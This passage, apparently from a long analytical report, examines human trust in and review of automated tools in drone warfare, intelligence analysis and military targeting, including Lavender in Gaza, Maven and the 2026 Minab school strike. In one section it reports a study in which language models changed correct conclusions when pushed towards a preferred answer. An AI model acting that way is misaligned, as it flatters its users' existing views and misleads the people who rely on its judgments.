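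Macdonald and Schneider tested whether experience with drones affected their respondents' views of them. On average, 20 percent of the aircraft respondents had directed were drones. Those with a higher share were slightly more favourable to drones, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = .308, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 31 percent of the time if experience made no difference). The preference for drones doubled among respondents who had more contact than average with drone crews, in person or by phone. This result was closer to statistical significance but did not reach it (p = .115).

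These figures weakly support the explanation from experience. The survey did not identify special operations controllers, the group with the most drone experience, so it may have missed the people who would show the clearest effect. It also used a snowball sample, in which respondents suggest other respondents, and such samples tend to include people who know each other and think alike. Anderson and colleagues add that joint fires observers lack the certification to control air strikes, so some answers came from people who would not make the choice.

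Their main evidence comes from the fight against the Islamic State group in Sirte, Libya, where more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", near enough to friendly troops to risk injuring them, and some landed within 25 metres. The controllers clearly relied on drones in exactly the situation where respondents had said they would rather not. But a Reaper's Hellfire missile has a smaller warhead than the bombs that fighter jets usually carry, which makes it safer at that distance. A controller could ask for a Reaper for that reason and still prefer a pilot overhead. Controllers' opinions may also have changed, since much of the campaign came after the survey.

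Askonas and Howard's figures on friendly fire are less persuasive. They count one documented case of a drone hitting US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, against dozens involving crewed aircraft, and suggest that the extra people who check a drone strike reduce the risk. But according to Anderson and colleagues, drones carried out only 7 to 9 percent of the Air Force's strikes in the region in 2015 and 2016. If drones and crewed aircraft were equally prone to error, drones would account for perhaps two to four of a few dozen cases, which is not far above the one recorded. In that one case, at least four groups of people had signed off on the strike. It was presumably the Predator attack during an ambush of Marines in April 2011, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*. As in Uruzgan, having many reviewers did not prevent the mistake.

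CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) predicted that troops would learn to trust drones. That is plausible for drones flown by people whose voices the controllers come to know. It is less obvious for drones that choose some of their own actions, because a controller can't radio the software to ask what the drone has detected.

### Ukrainian views of AI guidance

Newer drones do more of the flying, and some help find the target, so the pilot's job becomes watching and stepping in. In 2025, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine drone pilots to study the difficulties of intervening when an aircraft is in a highly automated state. Interviews with so few people can identify problems that designers have overlooked, but they can't show how common those problems are.

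Ukrainian forces have tried AI-assisted drones in far harsher conditions. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front. In a 2026 Military Times interview, which Air Force Times ran, he said that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company therefore leaves the strike to an operator's command, partly to protect civilians. The other Ukrainian drone companies that Military Times interviewed said they did the same.

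Matviyuk wants operators to do less of the work, and he thinks automatic targeting suits large offensives in which the targets are out in the open. This is a good example of calibrated trust, because his opinion of the software changes with the conditions in which it has to work. But he sells drones, and company directors may describe the procedure they intend more accurately than what a tired soldier does under fire.

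His figure concerns targets that the software misses. An operator who approves strikes mainly has to catch the opposite error, when the software marks something that isn't a target. Software that finds 45 of 100 hidden vehicles might also mark two civilian cars or 40, and operators would need to be far more vigilant in the second case. How well operators can protect civilians also depends on when they approve the strike. If an operator approves a target from a distance, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself because jamming has cut the link, the operator can't call it off when someone walks into view.

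## How do intelligence analysts decide whether to believe a machine's output?

The screeners who watched the Uruzgan convoy were doing an intelligence analyst's job. They studied raw material, judged what it showed, and passed the judgment to people who could act on it. Other analysts combine material such as intercepted messages, satellite pictures and news reports, and few of them have any say in a strike. But a commander who reads that a building is a weapons store usually can't check this himself, so the analyst may be the last person who could notice a machine's mistake.

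### The norms of the profession

Intelligence analysts have written rules for handling uncertainty, partly because the Butler Review found in 2004 that key British judgments before the invasion of Iraq had not reflected the limits of the underlying intelligence. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes these rules. Analysts should make clear how reliable their sources are and separate confirmed facts from interpretation and speculation. They should express likelihood using a "Probability Yardstick", which ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability, and rate their confidence in the analysis separately. Colleagues should challenge the result and consider other explanations, and someone else should be able to retrace the analyst's steps later.

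These rules are easier to apply to a human source than to a machine. An analyst can ask whether an informant saw the convoy himself, whether he has been right before, and what he gains by talking. An image detector may return only the label "missile launcher" and a score of 0.79. Unless someone has tested the detector on similar pictures, the analyst cannot assume that 79 out of 100 such labels are right. Dorton and Harper point out in *Trustable AI* that a commander would hardly accept ".79" as an explanation from a human analyst.

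Software now helps with most stages of intelligence work. The best-known use is image detection, which Project Maven brought to drone video, but Hughes and colleagues also list translation, speaker identification, triage of material collected in bulk, and summaries. In each of these tasks, the software can make some errors that an analyst has a fair chance of noticing and others that are much harder to find.

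| Task | An error the analyst can look at | An error that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Image detection | A lorry marked as a missile launcher | A launcher with no mark |
| Translation | A sentence that makes no sense | A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning |
| Search | An irrelevant document near the top | A vital document on page 40 of the results |
| Triage | A dull report with a high score | An important report with a low score |
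| Summary or draft | A claim that the cited report does not support | A caveat that the summary leaves out |

### What analysts ask for

In 2022 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, studied what intelligence analysts need before they can trust machine learning. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the researchers consulted people involved in the work and found that technical explanations tended to focus on mathematics. They recommended different explanations for data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies. They also wanted analysts to help test prototypes, because how people handle an output depends heavily on where they work.

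Hughes and colleagues did the follow-up for CETaS between June 2023 and January 2024, interviewing or holding focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They concluded that analysts should expect to see a model's error rates, the origin of its training data, and who built it. Analysts should also see its precision, the share of flagged items that are relevant, and its recall, the share of relevant items that it flags. Both change with the software's flagging threshold, so a single figure for either is not enough.

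The researchers also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials received outputs from a fictional machine-learning classifier during a scenario about election security. The officials examined these outputs much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret, and they wanted confirmation from ordinary sources. They were more willing to believe that AI could identify an event than that it could determine the cause. Only a minority asked how the model had been trained or tested, and officials with technical knowledge dominated the discussion. "I know so little about AI," one participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

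The officials knew researchers were watching and may have been more careful than usual. Their caution could be algorithm aversion, since they demanded more of the machine than of other sources, but it was reasonable to ask more of a system with no track record. Hughes and colleagues expect the demand for assurance to fall as people get used to AI in daily life. Familiarity would be a poor reason to demand less, because using a chatbot teaches a minister little about the error rate of a classifier built for intercepted messages.

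In ordinary work, senior readers have little time and accept an analyst's confidence rating without question. One participant thought a report had "gone wrong" if reading it required any skill. Hughes and colleagues therefore propose that analysts condense a model's technical measures into two, accuracy and past consistency, and then combine those into one rating of statistical confidence. This is sensible for the reader, who could still ask for a technical annex. But someone who sees only the final rating cannot catch the machine's error, so nearly all of the checking has to happen before the analyst sends the report.

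### Trust in the people behind the software

American analysts seem to judge a system partly by the people around it. In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) analysed 30 incidents in which US intelligence professionals had gained or lost trust in an AI system. He found 27 cases in which other people's dealings with the system had changed a participant's trust, 17 of them before the participant had used it. In ten cases, trust depended on whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the system.

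Another seven concerned the data. One participant distrusted a model because the analysts who labelled its training examples could not answer "I don't know" or record how confident they were. A model trained this way learns from guesses as if they were facts. This is a better reason for doubt than a general suspicion of machines, but an analyst would never learn it from the model's output.

Early results from nine incidents in naval intelligence suggest that understanding a system helps people use it selectively. Dorton and Harper found that whether users understood the software was a factor in eight of the nine, including all five in which trust fell. One of the other four is a clear case of calibrated trust. A signals intelligence collector knew that his system was good at flagging signals but poor at classifying them, so he kept using it to flag them and did the classifying himself.

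A sailor on an aircraft carrier off Virginia reported a dangerous aerial threat because the software had labelled it as one. He did not know that the software gave every track the most dangerous label it could not rule out. The tactical action officer realised from the location and other intelligence that the threat could not be there. He then distrusted the sailor's whole section, which took almost half the deployment to regain his trust. The officer caught the error because he had information from outside the system, but much of the blame fell on people who had never been told how the system behaved.

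The full study, *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022), found that explainability and performance were the most prominent factors in trust. Participants chose which events to describe, so the counts cannot show how often each kind of event happens. They also can't show whether the analysts who gained trust were right to do so.

Intelligence analysts often check a machine's answer against other sources, according to Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023). Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, observed and talked to analysts using both old and new systems. Some felt they were "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". Dstl thinks that AI can cut some decisions from weeks to minutes, but that people then lose part of the time saved working out how the system reached its answer.

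Sources that look separate may share the machine's errors. Hughes and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a biased model influences what an agency collects next. The new material has the same bias, so the model becomes more confident. An analyst who compares the model's output with the new material would find that they agree and might take this as confirmation.

### When an explanation only reassures

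An explanation is useful if it could show the analyst that the machine is wrong. Suppose an image detector labels a lorry as a missile launcher and highlights the part of the picture that most influenced the label. If it highlights the lorry's shadow, the analyst has a reason to reject the label. If it highlights the long cylinder on the back, she learns only that the software responded to the same feature she noticed, and the cylinder may still be a water pipe.

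The second kind of explanation can do harm. *AI and system developers*, from the British security research centre CREST, warns that people are good at inventing a story to fit almost any set of highlighted features, especially if they already had one in mind. An analyst who expected launchers would then become more certain without any new evidence.

Many analysts may not read a model's explanations of its output. *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (2025) describes civilian researchers who used a language model to analyse material such as interviews. Most judged the model by whether its results seemed meaningful. Only those who knew its limitations valued detailed reasons, and even they preferred to go straight to the data. Intelligence analysts have more training in doubting sources, so they may behave differently. But the better-informed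 users' preference makes sense, because the original interviews are independent of the model, unlike its account of its own reasoning.

This suggests that a link to the underlying picture or message is more useful than a paragraph of explanation. An agency could test this by giving analysts a mix of right and wrong outputs, some with explanations and some without. If the explanations make analysts accept more of the wrong outputs as well as more of the right ones, they increase reliance without improving oversight.

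### What a filter leaves out

None of these checks helps with an item that never reaches the analyst. Suppose an agency collects 100,000 messages in a day, of which 200 matter. If a filter passes 1 percent of the messages to an analyst and misses 5 percent of the relevant ones, the analyst never sees 10 messages that matter.

| | Analyst sees | Filter discards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 190 | 10 | 200 |
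| Irrelevant | 810 | 98,990 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

About four in five of the messages the analyst sees are irrelevant, and she will probably judge the filter by those 810 mistakes. They take up her time, but she can recognise and reject them. The ten relevant messages that the filter discarded are a greater danger, but they don't affect her opinion because she never sees them. If someone adjusted the filter to discard more of everything, she would see fewer irrelevant messages and might well trust it more, even though it would also be discarding more relevant ones.

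The filter is still much better than no filter. If she could read only 1,000 messages and chose them at random, she would find about two of the 200 relevant ones, compared with 190 using the filter. Hughes and colleagues argue on similar grounds that refusing to use AI could itself break the rule that assessments should be comprehensive.

The example also shows why an analyst needs more than one figure for accuracy. The filter sorts 99.2 percent of the messages correctly, but a useless filter that discarded everything would score 99.8 percent, because so few messages matter. That filter's recall would be zero, so analysts need to include recall when they condense the technical measures for their readers.

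Software that finds 95 percent of targets can still mislead analysts if its misses have a common cause. If three satellite pictures show a new rocket launcher and the software has an independent 5 percent chance of missing it in each, it will miss it in all three only once in 8,000 cases. But if the crew hid the launcher under the same netting each time, software that misses it in one picture will probably miss it in the others. An analyst might then take the lack of detections as evidence and report that there are no launchers.

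One of Dorton's participants lost trust in the AI because he couldn't tell whether it had missed something or had flagged it and a colleague had dismissed the flag. A record of dismissed flags would have resolved his uncertainty.

Designers can reduce misses by accepting more false detections. CREST's *A sea change for intelligence analysis* describes triage software that scores intelligence reports and deliberately errs towards scoring them too high, because analysts may never open the reports with low scores. But if the filter in the example passed 2,000 messages and missed only four relevant ones, the analyst would read twice as many messages to gain six relevant ones, and might overlook more than six through tiredness.

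Reading a sample of the discarded messages is a weak safeguard when misses are rare. The analyst would have to read about 6,600 of them to have an even chance of finding one of the ten relevant messages the filter wrongly discarded. It takes less work to plant messages already known to be relevant and count how many come through. If the filter missed 5 of 100, the agency could estimate that the filter's true miss rate was between about 2 and 11 percent. The estimate would hold only for messages like the planted ones.

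### Who wants analysts to use AI?

Much of this research comes from organisations with an interest in the adoption of these tools. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the 2024 CETaS study, and one of its four authors runs a company that works on human-machine teaming. Dorton and Harper worked for Sonalysts, a contractor, and the US Army funded their research. Dstl is part of the ministry whose analysts it studied. These connections gave the researchers access that outsiders rarely get, and the researchers did report problems, including both too much trust and too little. Still, volunteers in such studies may find it easier to criticise a tool than to admit that they no longer check its output.

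Claims about the benefits of AI need more caution. Hughes and colleagues repeat an estimate from the consultancy Deloitte that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year. In an article on AI and intelligence analysis, Deloitte offers ideas to organisations "seeking to speed adoption rates" and notes that nearly half of companies had not measured how AI was affecting their workers. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and an Australian institute argued that language models could revolutionise analysis. Their argument drew on workshops with technologists and with intelligence and defence officials. These participants are well placed to describe what the models might do, but they are not neutral.

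### Language models that summarise and draft

Language models have changed the analyst's task because they produce the kind of text that analysts write. In March 2024, *The Incalculable Element* (Brown, 2024) said that how quickly US intelligence should adopt them was still being "hotly debated". By June 2026, another article on the CIA's website, *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), was more concerned with how to audit their influence. It warns that existing methods cannot settle how to validate a machine-generated judgment or how to stop analysts' skills from declining. Secrecy makes adoption hard to measure from outside. Hughes and colleagues, for example, would not discuss in an unclassified report how far adoption had gone in British assessment bodies.

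Two of Dorton's participants said that colleagues who relied on AI no longer had the knowledge to spot its errors, which would weaken human oversight. Another participant described an AI that produced a number at once, while the analysts needed a month or more to find the real answer. By then people had "latched on" to the AI's figure, and the analysts had to tell them to admit the mistake to their bosses. Readers could also latch on to a report that a language model drafts in seconds, even if a careful analyst corrects it later.

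Summaries also have the same problem as the filter, on a smaller scale. If a model adds a false claim and cites a report for it, an analyst can open the report and find that the claim is not there. If the model leaves out the word "possible", she will notice only by reading the original, which the summary was supposed to spare her. The Predator crew over Uruzgan changed the meaning of the screeners' reports with that one word.

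How an analyst phrases a question can also affect the answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading language models on data analysis outside defence. The models most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often also the most likely to change it when pushed towards a particular answer. An agency that chose its model by the usual benchmarks could therefore get one that is more accurate in tests but more easily swayed by an analyst's existing theory.

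This complicates the popular suggestion that analysts should use AI to challenge their own assessments. A model whose answers follow the slant of the question will probably produce a good case against any judgment, which helps an analyst find alternatives she had not considered. But it might have produced an equally good case for the judgment if she had asked for one, so its agreement should not raise her confidence. She could ask the question both ways and see whether the conclusion changes. If it doesn't, the answer is at least stable, though it may still be wrong.

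Sources disagree somewhat about how much of this readers should be told. *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* recommends that analysts mark which parts came from AI and describe the prompts they used. Most of the British participants thought that final reports usually needed only a statement that AI was used, since the analyst remains responsible. Commentary in Just Security says intelligence professionals are responsible for understanding a system's training data, biases and ways of failing. The first two positions are compatible if the agency keeps the full record and the minister gets the short version. A colleague reviewing the draft needs the full record to try different prompts or see what the analyst changed.

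An agency could also log whether analysts open the original documents before they accept a summary. This would be better evidence of checking habits than interviews, but it would also change the job. Analysts who know that a manager counts their clicks may open every document without reading any. Vogel, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of AI on intelligence analysis*, consider management and accountability alongside the transparency of algorithms. Their research, supported by the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a North Carolina centre that works on tools for analysts, draws on studies of how electronic monitoring affects employees. Vogel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis*, argues that agencies need to consider such human factors before they design the systems, when it is still easy to decide what to log and who may see it.

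## What happens to human review when many targets must be approved quickly?

An analyst who opens the original picture before accepting a machine's label will catch some of its errors, but each check on a target takes time. When software finds targets faster, reviewers have to work faster too, unless the unit adds reviewers or leaves some targets alone. The US and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, put reviewers under this pressure from the first day, and a primary school was among the buildings hit that morning. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports more than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

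### From a detection to a strike

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* sets out the six phases of targeting in US doctrine: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision, the mission, and an assessment of the result. The table shows the points in this process where somebody could notice a mistake about a fixed site.

| Step | Who does it | What they look at |
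|---|---|---|
| Detection and nomination | Intelligence analysts, now often with software | Whether the object looks like a military target |
| Upkeep of the record | The agency assigned to that target | Whether the description is still true |
| Vetting (optional) | Intelligence staff | Whether the underlying intelligence is accurate |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | Whether the target, as described, is lawful |
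| Approval | A commander, usually a three-star general or admiral | Whether to strike it |
| Last look, 24 to 48 hours before | Human reviewers | Anything that seems out of place |
| Damage assessment | Analysts, after the strike | What the weapon hit and with what effect |

The details come from former officials and others who spoke to reporters, including those quoted in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) and Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The steps suit what the military calls deliberate targets, which planners choose in advance. If a missile launcher is about to drive away, people have to answer the same questions in minutes.

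Multiple review steps give less protection than their number suggests, because later reviewers mostly read what earlier ones wrote. If four reviewers each caught half of all errors independently, only one error in 16 would get past them. But if a building is described as part of a naval base, a lawyer will find it lawful to attack, and the commander will see the same description with the lawyer's approval attached. Just Security makes this point about legal review, which could not have exposed the error that led to the school strike.

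### How many minutes does each target get?

The average time available to review a target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the minutes each can work, divided by the number of targets. Suppose a headquarters has 20 analysts, three lawyers and one commander who can approve strikes, and each spends ten hours a day only reviewing targets.

| Targets per day | Time per target, 20 analysts | Three lawyers | One commander |
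|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours | 18 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 460 | 26 minutes | 4 minutes | 78 seconds |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 108 seconds | 36 seconds |

The staffing is invented, but the middle row matches a real pace. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, or about 460 a day. At that pace the commander's time limits review the most, and hiring more analysts would not give him more of it. He has to delegate approvals, approve targets in batches, or rely on summaries. These are ordinary ways to run a headquarters, but they mean that by signing he is stating his trust in his staff.

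Average figures can also mislead, because planners prepare many targets long before a war. The Washington Post reports that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites in Iran before the first strike, though planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks. Planners may therefore have studied a building struck in the first hour at length, perhaps years earlier. The building still needs a much shorter check just before the strike to confirm that nothing has changed, and a sudden rush of targets leaves too little time for that check.

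Software could give reviewers more time to judge each target. Imagine that an analyst spends 30 minutes on a target, 25 collecting files and five judging what they show. If software cuts the collecting to one minute, she could spend 29 minutes judging. Or her commander could ask for five times as many targets, which would still leave her five minutes to judge each one. But if her review lets through two bad targets in every 100, she would then approve ten bad targets in the time it used to take her to approve two.

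Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that forces have mainly taken the second option. He said they use targeting software to generate as many possible targets as they can, and reviewers get very little time to look at each. Neither he nor the Pentagon has published figures on how long American reviewers spent on each target.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

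The most specific public testimony about hurried review comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. The Conversation describes three systems. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, identifies buildings and other structures that militants may be using. According to one headline, it produced 100 targets a day. Lavender marks people it associates with armed groups. A third, called "Where's Daddy?", alerts the military when a marked person has gone home, often to his family.

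The thinking behind such systems predates the war. *The Human–Machine Team* was published under a pseudonym by a man since identified as the head of an Israeli intelligence unit. The book described people as a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, according to Progressive Hub. Someone who sees approval as a bottleneck will judge a review mainly by its speed.

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, a machine that selected suspects for the Israeli army. He based it on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the list of suspects had included as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Early in the war, the army gave officers general approval to use the list, without requiring them to find out why the machine had chosen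 a person or to read the raw intelligence. In an extract in Longreads (2024), one source said people often served as a "rubber stamp" and took about 20 seconds per target, only to make sure it was a man.

Common Dreams quotes a second source, identified as B., as saying that verification took "just a few seconds". He told +972 that officers checked for mistakes at first, but came to rely on the system and confirmed only that the target was male. The armed groups' fighters were men, so a woman's voice or name meant that the machine had made an error.

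+972 reported that the army had approved the use of Lavender after a sample suggested that it was right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake. An officer who checked only the suspect's sex would remove the women but catch almost no other errors, so a civilian man with a militant's name or old telephone would be approved. The officers' 20-second reviews would still have met the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set for autonomous attacks.

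Lack of time cannot fully explain such a short check. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which 20 officers could finish in just over one ten-hour day. At ten minutes each, the same officers would have needed about a month. The source who mentioned 20 seconds also told +972 that he handled dozens of targets a day. Checking 60 targets at that rate would have taken him 20 minutes. He presumably had other duties, but a large army that wanted each identification examined for ten minutes could have found the people to do it.

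The Israeli military disputes much of this account. According to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it told reporters that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" but has information management tools that help analysts gather and analyse intelligence. It also said, according to the AI Incident Database, that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify a target. In November 2023, though, the military had acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

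The disagreement is partly about words. An officer who receives a list from a program that combines records and scores each person might call the program an AI system, while a spokesman might call it an information tool. The statement about independent examinations describes a rule, while the officers described what they did, so both could be true. Six anonymous witnesses cannot establish how common 20-second checks were across the army, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk. But the army has not released records it holds that could settle the question, such as how long officers kept each file open and how many names they rejected.

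In December 2024 a Washington Post investigation of Israel's use of AI described an argument inside the military over the quality of machine-derived intelligence and whether it received enough scrutiny. Some scholars think the reporting points less to hasty operators than to the thresholds their commanders had set for how much corroboration a target needed and how many civilian deaths the army would accept for it. An officer who applies a lax threshold carefully will approve the same strike as one who rushes. This reading fits the arithmetic above, and it also fits the change B. described if officers stopped checking because nobody required them to continue.

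Reviewers may also have relied on software to estimate civilian harm. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes data that the Israeli military had posted online, apparently by mistake, and that the group found in May 2024. It included what looked like operational data from systems for monitoring evacuations and projecting how many civilians an attack would harm. An officer who carefully compared a target's value with such a projection would be weighing one software estimate against another.

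### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's planning program, which grew out of Project Maven. Staff use it to combine satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and supply data on one screen. Albergotti describes users planning strikes by clicking and dragging, while the program suggests targets and ranks ways to hit them. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for it.

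Much of Maven's reputation rests on a comparison that implies a roughly hundredfold increase in output per person. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people, had matched the targeting efficiency of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that employed more than 2,000.

The staffing figures do not directly measure errors. Many of the 2,000 staff must have been moving information between systems that did not connect, and software can do that work without weakening a headquarters' protection against mistakes. But some of those people would have known a district or noticed that a photograph was old, and others would have asked what a building was. With a hundredth of the staff and the same number of targets, each target gets a hundredth of the human attention. An exercise with planted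 errors could test whether more of them are missed as a result.

In *Digital Targeting* (2024), the sociologist Anthony King argues that armed forces have used AI mainly to process data for the people who plan and approve strikes, and much less to replace them with autonomous weapons. If he is right, how a headquarters is organized matters at least as much as the algorithm. Two staffs using the same version of Maven could review targets very differently, depending on their size, the data they load, and the evidence their commander requires before approving a target.

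Accounts of Maven's part in the Iran war differ. The Washington Post writes that Maven identified targets for the American campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day with Claude's help. Albergotti's sources say that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, and that fixed sites in Iran came from lists Central Command had kept for decades. The accounts are compatible if "identified" sometimes means choosing and ranking entries from an existing list, in which case any errors in the list would carry over into Maven's ranking.

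Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools could cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". That promise doesn't cover how long people have to decide or what they can see.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, and its building had once belonged to the base. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a US military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible. Israel said it had no part in the strike.

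Published counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. O'Connor gives the lowest figure, which includes 120 children, and Iranian state media reported the highest, with 168 children and 14 adults. Just Security reported at least 165 dead and the Washington Post at least 175. The counts differ most on the number of children, and no independent body appears to have published a full count.

By 2026 the building had been a school for about a decade. According to The Washington Post's analysis of satellite images, the wall separating it from the base went up in 2015, and the separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017. Just Security says the school had a website or similar online presence for years, and Albergotti says Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

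The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the main US database of potential targets, still had the building labelled as part of the base. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore report in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that Central Command then created coordinates for the strike from outdated information. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building had been listed as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot nearby, so the building's official description is uncertain.

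The Decoder, summarising an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, in a digital tool that was not connected to the target database. The note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates, and its automated replacement is years late.

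The age of the pictures does not explain everything. According to the Decoder, the New York Times found that planners had used images seven years old. Pictures from 2019 would have been taken after the wall, the new entrances and the play area appeared. If that report is right, the planners' own images may have shown the evidence, but a reviewer would have needed a reason to compare them with earlier ones. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers who noticed something odd in the last look before a strike would have sent the images for a computer comparison that can detect small changes. But reviewers have no reason to ask for that comparison when the label matches what they expect.

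### The warnings

In July, CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) explains that the warnings were built into the platform staff use to develop targets. Common Dreams quotes the warnings as saying that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Two of CNN's three sources gave "expediency" as the motive, saying that commanders did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war.

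If this account is accurate, the software gave a correct warning and people overruled it, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. But the warning was a general one about the age of the intelligence, and nothing in the reports suggests that it mentioned a school. If most entries on a list have an alert, it does little to help a commander decide which entry to worry about, and he may come to treat it as a formality.

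Heeding the alerts might not have taken long. If 600 of 1,000 targets had carried an alert, and an analyst had needed half an hour to compare each site with a recent picture, thirty analysts could have done the work in one ten-hour day. The real numbers are secret, and some sites would have needed longer. But a school building does not move, so the only urgency came from the date chosen for the attack. Commanders could also have left the doubtful sites off the first day's list and struck the rest on time.

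The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends on the time and resources available. According to Just Security, using old data is difficult to reconcile with that standard when the site was fixed and unclassified images showed its civilian use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) presented the same view in March, before the reports of bypassed warnings.

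There may have been one more chance to stop after the first missile. Just Security writes that the head teacher then moved pupils to a prayer room and called parents, and that the second missile hit that room. This implies a gap of some minutes, when someone watching might have seen children. But a father who was outside told the Washington Post that more blasts came five or ten seconds after the first one he heard, which would have left no time for review. Investigators could determine the gap from the launch records, which would also show whether anyone had to approve the later missiles separately.

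### Did AI cause the strike?

AI was suspected at first, but Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed human analysts, who had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Just Security also notes that officials considered an AI error unlikely. A former senior defense official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. AI almost certainly did not generate this target, since the entry was wrong years before anyone used Maven against Iran.

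These statements leave open whether Maven ranked the site or passed on its coordinates. A clean display can make a ten-year-old label look current, and Just Security warns that software could give an old error a "false aura of analytical confidence". AI may also have contributed indirectly, by making it possible to strike so many targets at once that vetting fell behind. In November, O'Connor wrote that media reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but he does not say what the reliance consisted of. Nothing published so far shows that a person accepted a recommendation from Maven to strike the school.

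Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because it can take in far more information than human staff and a simple internet search would have found the school. Targeting experts cited by the Decoder suggest automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine. That would be useful, and a flag reading "possible school" would be much harder to dismiss than one reading "old data". But someone would still need the time and the instructions to act on it, and according to CNN's sources, commanders had already ignored the flags they had.

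Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. Vetting intelligence is optional in US doctrine, and the Decoder reports that it is still unclear whether Central Command vetted the intelligence for this target. A former intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign.

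### An unpublished investigation

As of early December 2026, the Pentagon has published no findings from its inquiry into the Iran school strike. It assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version of the report in April. In July, Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Central Command had held the report since April and had restricted access to the interviews with those involved. The same month, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers had demanded its release. O'Connor confirmed on 26 November that the findings were still secret. President Trump has said he doubts there can be a conclusive report.

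The military also left out a standard step. A full damage assessment has three stages. Within a week, analysts finished the first two, which cover what the weapon hit and how badly. The third is a review of all the relevant intelligence, usually by the DIA, and as of early July nobody had ordered it. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the inquiry took time because the failures went back years and involved several layers.

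Both explanations may be partly true, but the delay does practical harm. Cohen's sources said that information from the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. The process that produced the wrong entry for the school also maintained thousands of other entries, and while the findings are withheld, the people who approve targets cannot learn which of those to distrust.

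### Fewer people to check for civilians

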